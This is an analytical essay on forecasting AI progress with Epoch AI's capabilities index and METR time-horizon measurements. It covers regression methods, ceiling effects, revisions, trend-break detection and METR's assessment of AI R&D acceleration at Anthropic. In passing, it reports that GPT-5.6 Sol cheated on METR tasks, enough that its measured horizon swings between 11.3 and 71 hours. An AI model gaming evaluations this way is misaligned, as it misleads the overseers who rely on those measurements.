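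Developers had reported the new models' results mostly on recent benchmarks, so the forecaster then added four of these to the ECI: SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work in a computer's command line), ARC-AGI-2 (a harder set of visual puzzles) and GDPval-AA (professional tasks). The refitted index used ten benchmarks, all either agentic or difficult reasoning tests.

The next step was to regress the logarithm of METR's time horizon on this index, separately for the 50% and 80% horizons. The regression used eight models, all released in 2025 after o3. The strongest had twice the weight of the weakest, on the theory that new models resemble recent ones most. The line fit GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 very well, but both were among the eight models, so this doesn't show how well it predicts new ones. OpenAI's models tended to fall above the line and Anthropic's slightly below it.

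The regression's estimate for Codex agreed with the crowd's forecast, but its estimate for Opus 4.6 was a far longer horizon than the crowd had expected. The two models had only one benchmark in common, Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%. Opus's estimate was higher because of its very high score on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest of the ten tests according to the index. Codex had no ARC-AGI-2 score, and its estimate used only three results, one fewer than Epoch's minimum for a published ECI.

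The forecaster didn't trust the high figure for Opus because Anthropic had reported a score for ARC-AGI-2 but not for SWE-bench Pro, which suggested it might have picked its best results. Anthropic's models had also fallen slightly below the line before. The forecaster lowered both estimates and moved them closer together, to about 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of benchmark scores, including an outstanding one on ARC-AGI-2. Refitting with these scores lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-bench Pro. As a result, Opus lost much of its credit for ARC-AGI-2, Codex gained credit for SWE-bench Pro, and Codex moved slightly ahead, although neither model had taken another test.

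This effect can be strong. Suppose a model scores 69% on a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, which implies an ability of 158. If a refit lowers the difficulty to 145, the same score implies an ability of 153. The estimate changes less when several other scores support it, but Opus 4.6 had only four scores, and one of them dominated the estimate.

The refit predicted a horizon of 11 hours for Gemini 3.1 Pro, well ahead of the other models. The forecaster expected less, because Gemini 3 Pro's horizon had been 18.5% below its fitted value, and the same shortfall would have reduced the 11 hours to nine. The forecaster published the refit on 20 February, the day METR added Opus 4.6 and Codex to its chart.

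Opus 4.6 tests the method better than Codex does, because the index and the crowd had roughly agreed about Codex. METR put Opus at about 12 hours. The crowd's forecast of 7.9 hours was a third too low, and the forecaster's 8.7 was more than a quarter too low. The first regression had correctly put Opus well above the crowd's figure. The forecaster's correction for selective reporting and the refit both moved the estimate in the wrong direction, and the refit left Opus well below Gemini's 11 hours.

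The correction was still reasonable given what the forecaster knew. Companies do select their best results, and one outcome doesn't show that Anthropic didn't do so here. The past shortfall of Anthropic's models was weaker evidence for the correction, because it was slight and came from only part of an eight-model sample. It also conflicted with the broader finding that Claude models are better at code than their general ability suggests. Finally, METR's measurement was very uncertain at that length, so some of the gap between the forecast and the 12-hour result may come from measurement error.

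The larger problem was that the prediction came without a range. Suppose the eight models typically missed the line by 0.3 doublings, about the size of Gemini 3 Pro's shortfall, and the new model was one step beyond the strongest of them. A 90% prediction interval would then extend about 0.74 doublings on either side of the predicted 8.7 hours, from 5.2 to 14.5 hours. METR's 12 hours is well within that range, but the range is so wide that it also includes every other figure discussed here, from the crowd's 7.9 hours to Gemini's 11.

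### Five index points per doubling

A simpler method converts ECI gains to time-horizon doublings without a regression. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the ECI, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double in 5/14 of a year, or about 130 days.

The formula from Ho and colleagues gives nearly the same rule. A doubling requires ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.188 of their units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 ECI points apart, and the paper puts the gap at 0.84 units for the June 2024 version of Sonnet and 0.68 for the October version. A doubling therefore takes 4.5 ECI points using the June version or 5.5 using the October version. The two rules aren't independent, since both come from much the same benchmark scores and METR measurements.

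Epoch doesn't specify whether it means the 50% or the 80% horizon. The choice makes little difference to the rate of growth, because METR finds very similar trends for both, but it greatly affects the level. A forecaster who wants an 80% horizon therefore has to start from a measured 80% horizon.

The rule comes from a limited range of scores. Ho and colleagues used mainly models from 2023 onward, so their conversion runs roughly from GPT-4, at an ECI of about 126, to GPT-5, whose time horizon METR estimated at two hours and 17 minutes. When Epoch launched the index in late 2025, the top models scored only a little above 150. A forecast for a model at 155 extrapolates slightly beyond that range, while one for a model at 170 assumes that the rule still holds after several more doublings of the time horizon.

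It seems to have been changing already. For models released since 2024, METR's doubling time on the newer task set is 89 days, and the ECI rises by only 3.4 points in that time.

Results from later models imply different numbers of ECI points per doubling of the time horizon. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI and had a horizon of 214 minutes on METR's newer tasks. Opus 4.6 didn't beat Codex's ECI record of 156.2, so it was at most 6.2 points above GPT-5. At five points per doubling, its horizon should have been at most 8.4 hours, but METR's estimate is 12. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1, which predicts a horizon of about 16.6 hours. METR's estimate is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and 71 if those attempts are excluded, so it is unclear whether the prediction was too high or too low.

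The choice of rule makes little difference over the next few index points but matters much more over a long stretch. A gain of two points lengthens the horizon by 32% if a doubling takes five points and by 50% if it takes 3.4. Claude Fable 5.2, at 173.4, is 23.4 points above GPT-5, so its horizon would be 91 hours under the five-point rule and 420 hours under the 3.4-point rule.

Ho and colleagues extrapolated even further with their own conversion, to a horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula gives 17 weeks only if each week has 168 hours, but METR counts skilled working time. In 40-hour working weeks, the same horizon would be about 70 weeks.

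A safer approach is to start from the most recent model that has both an ECI and a reliable METR measurement, and to convert only the ECI difference between that model and the new one. The result still includes errors from both the index forecast and the conversion. If the new model's ECI is uncertain by three points either way, that alone makes the result uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in each direction under the five-point rule.

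## Using time-horizon estimates near the limit of the task set

Few of METR's measurements of recent models are a safe starting point for a forecast. METR added its warning about values above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, the day it put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on its chart. A value above 16 hours still contains some information, and how much depends on how METR converts successes and failures into a number of hours.

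### From task results to hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps of software work that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 ranged from one minute to 30 hours, and the last seven were machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. The method has four steps:

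1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. Times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes give 60 minutes.
2. The AI model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance.
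3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. It gives less weight to tasks from large families, so 16 similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve in the third step is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

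Here, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each model.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's original horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

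### What the slope adds

Under the formula, the 80% horizon is ln 4 / β, or 1.39 / β, doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. On the original task set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of four hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings, so the slope β is 0.41.

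Opus 4.5's curve is unusually flat. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a ratio of five gives a slope of 0.60. The table compares Opus 4.5 with a hypothetical model that has the same 50% horizon and this more typical slope.

| Human time for the task | Opus 4.5, slope 0.41 | Typical model, slope 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% | 97% |
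| 27 minutes | 80% | 89% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 26% |

Opus 4.5 does better on long tasks than OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in the same month, but fails more often on short ones. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 173 minutes and an 80% horizon of 32 minutes on the same task set. Opus 4.5 held the record for the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was slightly shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's.

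*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler account of the gap, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task's human time. The 80% horizon would then always be 32% of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 this gives 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 80% horizon. The 50% horizon is typically four to six times the 80% horizon, which is also more than the 3.1 times that a constant failure rate implies, so it is safer to use a measured 80% horizon than to calculate one from the 50% horizon.

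### When a model solves most of the long tasks

METR can bracket a model's horizon only if the model fails a fair number of tasks longer than it. Suppose the only evidence about a strong model's limit comes from ten tasks that each take a person 12 hours, and that its slope is known to be 0.4. The formula then gives these horizons:

| Tasks solved out of ten | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12 hours |
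| 6 | 24 hours |
| 7 | 52 hours |
| 8 | 133 hours |
| 9 | 541 hours |
| 10 | No finite value |

A sixth success adds 12 hours to the horizon, while a ninth adds more than 400. Near the top, one broken task or lucky run can therefore change the estimate greatly. The real fit also uses shorter tasks, but these provide little information about where a strong model starts to fail.

Claude Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of the task set in February 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from five to 66 hours. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

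The estimate is noisy. Its 95% interval, from five to 66 hours, covers 3.7 doublings. A 95% interval is about 3.9 standard errors wide, so the standard error is roughly 0.95 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, that equals 124 days, or about four months of progress on the trend. The interval extends 1.3 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above it.

With an error that large, we can't tell from a single result which of the usual doubling times is right. Forecasts based on doubling times of 89 and 197 days differ by only 1.1 doublings after six months, barely more than one standard error. After a year they differ by 2.3 doublings, which we might begin to detect from one result, but forecasts based on 89 and 131 days would still differ by only 1.3.

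Some of this error cancels out when comparing models tested on the same tasks, which is why Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon. Less of it cancels near the limit of the task set, because the estimate for Opus 4.6 depends heavily on a few very long tasks that hardly affect the estimate for GPT-4.

METR estimated a longer horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Measured in doublings, this interval is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, at 2.7, but it can't show how the model would do on tasks longer than any in the set, because METR calculates it with a bootstrap over its own task families, tasks and runs. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a commentary from that month, describes excitement on social media, including a suggestion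 that AI was "taking off". A lower bound at the edge of the task set is weak evidence for that, since it fits an ordinary continuation of the trend about as well.

### Keeping a lower bound in the trend

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits a trend to METR's time horizons and omits every model with an estimate above 16 hours. This keeps unreliable estimates out of the fit, but it also selects models by their results. If several models have a true horizon of 16 hours and a standard error of 0.95 doublings, half of them will score above 16 hours and be left out. The rest will have a typical score of about 9.5 hours, so the trend will appear to slow even if it hasn't.

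One remedy is to end the fit at the date when the best models reached the ceiling and leave out all later models, including those with low scores. Another is to treat the result as a lower bound. The fit should then score a trend line by the probability that a measurement would come out above 16 hours, rather than by how close the line passes to the measured value. With a total error of one doubling, that probability is 16% if the line passes through eight hours, 50% if it passes through 16 and 84% if it passes through 32. This penalises slow trends without favouring any particular value above the ceiling. Statisticians call this censored regression, and most statistical software can run it.

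### How revisions move old values

GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose 55% on METR's new task set of January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1. That is 0.63 doublings, or almost three months at a doubling time of 131 days. Most of the new estimates were within the old intervals, but the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 dropped to 3.6 minutes, just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

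Adding long tasks made the top estimates more precise. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 21 hours to 12. However, METR had measured how long people take for only five of the new set's 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and the other 26 have estimated times. In the old set, METR had measured six of 14.

METR also changed the software that runs its tests. On the old tasks, the change lowered o3's horizon from 94 to 78 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. METR found that o3 really did perform a little worse under the new software, perhaps because of the different scaffold. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was almost the same under the old software (116 minutes) as under the new (119 minutes).

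In February, METR published a horizon of 14 hours and 30 minutes for Opus 4.6. On 3 March it revised its estimates again to correct a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when data are thin. The correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, and the Opus 4.6 estimate fell to about 12 hours. Starting from GPT-5 in the January table, a doubling time of 89 days gives a forecast of 14.8 hours for Opus 4.6. That is about 2% above the February figure and 23% above the March one. The February figure is the fairer comparison because the January table contained the same mistake.

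In another piece listed in METR's *Notes*, dated 20 March, Alexander Barry examines how modelling choices affect the estimates. One of his alternatives gives all models the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that this version predicted left-out results better than METR's separate slopes in Barry's tests, and they found the same on all but one of 12 measures. With a shared slope, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every model, so Opus 4.5 could not lead at one success rate and trail at the other. Much of the variation in that ratio under separate slopes may therefore be noise.

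Nguyen and Fithian also dropped the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They used results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

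This matters especially for the 80% horizon. If success hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, a small shift in a model's success rate can move its 80% horizon by several doublings. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is at the upper end of that range. Opus 4.6's is about 70 minutes, where the success curve is steeper and the horizon is easier to locate.

### The November 2026 update

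On 20 November 2026, METR published its answer to the ceiling problem, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured public models on abilities relevant to AI research, and modelled an index called the MCI in addition to time horizons. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

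The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He also reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days, which is between METR's January figures of 89 and 131 days.

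Taking Astra's time horizon as a 40-hour working week allows a rough check on earlier forecasting rules. Astra came out 210 days after Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Doubling times of 197, 131 and 89 days would predict 25, 37 and 62 hours for Astra. The 131-day doubling time comes closest, but the error in the Opus 4.6 estimate is large enough that any of the three could be right.

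Astra's horizon can also be estimated from its ECI score, which is 16 points above GPT-5's. GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes, so Astra's should be 33 hours if the horizon doubles every five ECI points, or 93 hours if it doubles every 3.4. The older five-point rule came closer to the reported figure, which weakens the case that the relationship between ECI and horizon has changed. Both checks compare a rounded figure from a news report with measurements on an older task set, so they can reveal a large error but can't settle a difference of ten hours.

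The models did much worse on work that requires judgement. In one test they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another they scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that the results didn't surprise him. According to the magazine, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction.

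A test that every model fails gives a forecaster only an upper bound on ability and no trend to extend, while a test that every model passes gives only a lower bound. If a model fails all 20 of 20 independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still 14%. The next model could therefore produce a few useful designs without a sudden leap in ability. The time horizon measured on checkable tasks gives no basis for predicting when that will happen.

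### Whose hours the horizon counts

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR tests models on contrived tasks and bases its human completion times on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

METR's data partly support the complaint about sample size. Nguyen and Fithian report that about four people typically attempted each task, and that METR uses an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it couldn't obtain a valid measured time. The human times for the original tasks longer than a minute also exclude failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues collected 558 human attempts at these tasks, of which only 286 succeeded. If the people who failed would have needed longer, the published times are too short.

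METR thinks its times probably overstate, on balance, how long an expert would need in an ordinary job, because its testers lack an employee's background knowledge of the work. This is despite their skill: METR describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own code, the contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

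A factor of five to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, so at a doubling time of 131 days, a horizon measured in maintainers' hours would trail METR's figure by 10 to 18 months. Witkin therefore has good reason to object when people draw conclusions about jobs from the level of the graph.

His criticism applies less to the growth rate. If all human times are too long by a factor of two, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. Kwa and colleagues similarly argue that the trend would still lead to very capable agents within a decade even if their absolute measurements were off by a factor of ten.

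This defence works only if the error is about the same for short and long tasks. Suppose human times are correct for one-hour tasks but double the true time for tasks rated at 16 hours, and the measured horizon goes from one hour to 16 hours in 400 days. That looks like four doublings of 100 days each, but the true increase is from one hour to eight, or three doublings of about 133 days each. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, so it couldn't rule out this kind of error.

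Witkin's criticism affects a forecast of METR's next published value least, because METR will score the next model against the same human times as the current one, whether or not those times are right. The criticism would matter for this forecast only if METR revised the times first.

### Which figure to use

The 50% horizon is the best choice while the estimate is well below the ceiling and the model still fails many longer tasks. On Time Horizon 1.1, a sensible test is whether the upper end of the 95% interval is below 16 hours. GPT-5 (eight hours) and Opus 4.5 (12 hours) pass. Opus 4.6 fails even though its central estimate is below 16 hours, so a trend fit should use its full interval and therefore give it much less weight.

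When the 50% horizon gets too close to the ceiling, the 80% horizon can continue the series. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, so reaching 16 hours would take almost four more doublings, or about 16 months at a doubling time of 131 days. The 80% horizon is also the better choice for a question about reliability. The ceiling can still affect this figure, because METR fits one curve to all the tasks and poor information about the longest ones affects its slope. The whole series should use measured 80% values, and differences between models below 30 minutes deserve little weight.

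Neither figure can be used to work out a horizon at 99% success. The fitted curve for Opus 4.5 would give about seven seconds, while the typical slope would give 84 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

If METR publishes a result as "at least 16 hours", the forecaster should keep the words "at least". Such a result shows that the model reached 16 hours, but not whether it reached 30, or how many times longer its horizon is than its predecessor's. A forecast question with a threshold above the longest horizon the task set can measure should name the task set, and become void if METR gives only a lower bound below that threshold.

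Sometimes it is better not to use a time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended so heavily on how METR treated cheating that no average of the three values makes a good starting point. A horizon is also a poor starting point when the only available value comes from a different task set and METR hasn't measured an earlier model on both sets. In these cases the forecaster can predict the model's ECI instead, and convert it to hours only if the question requires it.

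## Telling a one-off jump from a lasting change of pace

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 173.4 on the ECI in November 2026, when Epoch AI's trend line gave about 168. The high score may have been luck, in which case the trend has not changed. Anthropic may have made a one-time gain, after which progress continues from a higher level at the old 14 points a year. Or progress may have sped up permanently, which would be a trend break.

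All three fit Fable 5.2's score but give very different forecasts for later models. The last column of this table assumes that the pace doubled to 28 points a year when Fable 5.2 came out.

| Next flagships | Luck | One-time jump | Doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January 2027 | 170.3 | 175.7 | 178.1 |
| Mid-March 2027 | 172.7 | 178.1 | 182.7 |
| Mid-May 2027 | 175.0 | 180.4 | 187.4 |

The next flagship should show whether Fable 5.2 was lucky, because the forecasts for luck and for a jump are 5.4 points apart on every date. It will be much weaker evidence about whether the pace has doubled. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance of luck, 50% of a jump and 30% of a doubled pace, and expects forecast errors to have a standard deviation of two points. A score of 177 in January would reduce the chance of luck to almost nothing, but would raise the chance of a jump only to 61% and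 of a doubled pace only to 39%.

A faster pace takes time to produce a gap. At an extra 14 points a year, a 5.4-point lead over the old line takes about four and a half months, so the pace would have had to change in late June. GPT-6 Astra should then have scored about 168 in September, but it scored 166. The measurement error is 1.5 points, so this shortfall is only mild evidence for a one-off jump rather than an earlier change of pace.

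Progress slowed after the largest single increase in the ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026. That increase came when OpenAI's o1 beat o1-mini by six points in 96 days, a rate of about 23 points a year. A forecast that assumed this rate would continue would have predicted about 149 for the next record holder, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored 144.6, slightly below the long-run trend line.

### How soon a doubling becomes visible

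If progress doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, the new trend line is 2.3 points above the old one after two months and 7 points above it after six. A single score has an error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two scores has an error of about 2.1. The two-month gap is barely larger than the error in the difference, but the six-month gap is more than three times that error.

The table gives the chance of detecting a doubling of the rate if a new record arrives every two months, each score has an error of 1.5 points, and the forecaster knows the old rate exactly and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm.

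| Months since the change | No jump possible | Jump possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 29% |
| 4 | 97% | 71% |
| 6 | Over 99% | 97% |

If a jump can be ruled out, the old trend gives the starting level, and the forecaster only has to estimate how fast the new scores diverge from it. If a jump is possible, the forecaster has to estimate both the level and the slope from the new scores, which takes about two months longer. Smaller changes in pace take even longer to detect. When a jump is possible, the chance of detecting a 40% rise in pace is only 40% after six months and takes a year to reach 95%.

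Real forecasters will do worse than this because models depart from the trend for reasons other than measurement error, and nobody knows the date of a change in advance. Repeating the test after every record also adds a new chance of a false alarm each time. Twelve independent tests, each with a 5% risk, have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Since people usually start looking after a surprising score, the fairest test leaves that score out and uses only later models.

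### The speed-up of 2024

The best-documented trend break is the one Epoch AI dates to 8 April 2024. Epoch calculated ECI scores for 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record. It then fitted two straight lines that met at a break date, tried 5,000 possible dates, and chose the one with the smallest squared error. The slope was 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it, which Epoch describes as a 90% acceleration. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration of 40%, in October 2024.

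A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch compared them using AIC and BIC, two measures that penalise extra parameters. Lower values are better. On AIC, the bent line scored 43.6 against 48.8 for the straight line, which favours a break by about 13 to one. On BIC, it scored 47.0 against 50.4, which favours a break by about six to one. In 2,000 random resamples of the records, the bent line scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC.

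This is good evidence that the pace changed, but the date and size of the change are still quite uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Its interval for the date spans 17 months, from March 2023 to August 2024, even though the data extend 20 months past the estimated break. Epoch also didn't compare the bent line with a smooth exponential, so the pace may have changed gradually rather than at a single date.

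A model made of two lines that must meet can't represent a jump. Epoch AI dropped this requirement in its April 2026 follow-up by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, and found both a one-off jump and a trend about two to three times as steep. Scores from a later Epoch AI table give a rough idea of the jump's size. In September 2024, Google's best non-reasoning model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 132.7, while o1-mini, released twelve days earlier, scored 136.6. By December, the best non-reasoning model scored 135.2 and o1 scored 142.7, so the gap grew from about four points to seven and a half.

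The follow-up found that progress sped up on three of its four measures, the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line fitted the results best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. There was also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the follow-up could have missed a real speed-up.

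The three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and developers can train on the result. Forecasters have less reason to use the faster rate for other kinds of benchmarks. On the ECI itself, the faster pace has lasted. Epoch's current figure of 14 points a year is within its study's range of 13 to 18 for the period after the break.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

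Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview raised this question again in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an online analysis of the model, states the size of the gain in its title. At 14 points a year, eight months of progress is 9.3 points and two months is 2.3, so the gain would be about seven points larger than expected.

According to the analysis, Anthropic may have used more training compute than its own trend would suggest. Leaked information described a new tier of Anthropic models, called Capybara, that was larger than the existing Opus tier. If Anthropic did use more compute, the gain might be temporary, and later models would improve more slowly, though perhaps still faster than before. The analysis also gives a reason to doubt the size of the jump. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, and if it optimises its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks,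 its scores will be higher than Epoch's.

METR's time horizons gave weaker evidence of a jump. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a model released two months later should reach about 16.5 hours, and METR's figure for Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". However, AISI saw a large jump in hacking skills.

Later public scores gave some evidence against a lasting change of pace. If the new pace had been eight months of progress every two months, the ECI would have been rising by 56 points a year. Starting from GPT-5.5 Pro's record of 161.7 in April, it would have reached about 169 by Fable 5's release in June. Fable 5 scored 162.5, within a point of Epoch's ordinary trend line. Mythos Preview may still have been a real jump for Anthropic, but a forecast that extended its pace would have badly overestimated the next record.

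Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a one-off jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He argues that this reading fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Outsiders only got access to those models' scores in November.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and internal surveys, and they held about 15 interviews. METR's public report is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

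METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Taking the other evidence into account as well, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

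Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, its report on tests of the model, gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR gives a higher figure, which it attributes to new, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

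Anyone who adds unreleased models to a trend has to date them the same way as released ones. If released models are dated by their release and unreleased ones by the end of their training, a two-month gap between those dates equals 2.3 points of progress at the old pace. That could make progress look faster when only the dating has changed.

Anthropic's other estimates were also lower. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Anthropic's public risk report in August gave "less than a factor of 2", but METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who presented the findings on the 80,000 Hours podcast. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration".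 The estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are not enough to show that the speed-up is growing, because all three are within METR's interval and the 1.97 came from data for August.

METR believes about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considers this number very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. The cause matters for the forecast because a one-time improvement in methods would eventually stop speeding up progress, while better models could raise the pace again by speeding up work on their successors. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

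In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because people put little effort into them and individual productivity doesn't translate directly into company-wide progress. Even if the twelvefold gain for individuals and the twofold gain in the index were both accurate, most of the individual gain would not have shown up in the index.

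Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agrees that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says many of METR's conclusions match his own and promises an analysis from Anthropic. METR itself warns that much of the hidden evidence can be interpreted in several ways. A forecaster should therefore treat the doubling as the judgement of well-informed experts, and use their range of 1.3 to 3 rather than the narrower interval from the index.

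In its August report, Anthropic didn't accept that its models had reached a threshold it had set for itself, which Rodriguez describes as AI speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic now says, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed the two-years-in-one threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models. This is useful information about those models, but it doesn't include a score or a date.

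### Other explanations for the doubling

Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord favors the jump explanation. Ord argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain, and that without this gain the pace is only about 1.4 times the old one. The two estimates are compatible if a year at the new pace brings 1.4 years' worth of old progress and the bigger run adds another half-year's worth, for a total of 1.9. A forecaster who expects no further run of that kind would then use 1.4 for the coming year.

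Ord's figure is just below METR's interval for the index, but that isn't a strong argument against it, because METR's fit didn't include a jump, and the interval would be too narrow if there was one. However, METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out, and almost every version gave about twice the old pace. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies instead that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion. That may be true, but the argument then depends on evidence that Ord can't see.

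A company's speed-up may only reflect catching up with its rivals, which is a more serious problem for forecasting the industry's next record. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less to the tests than its rivals had. METR also says that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any speed-up measured against that period.

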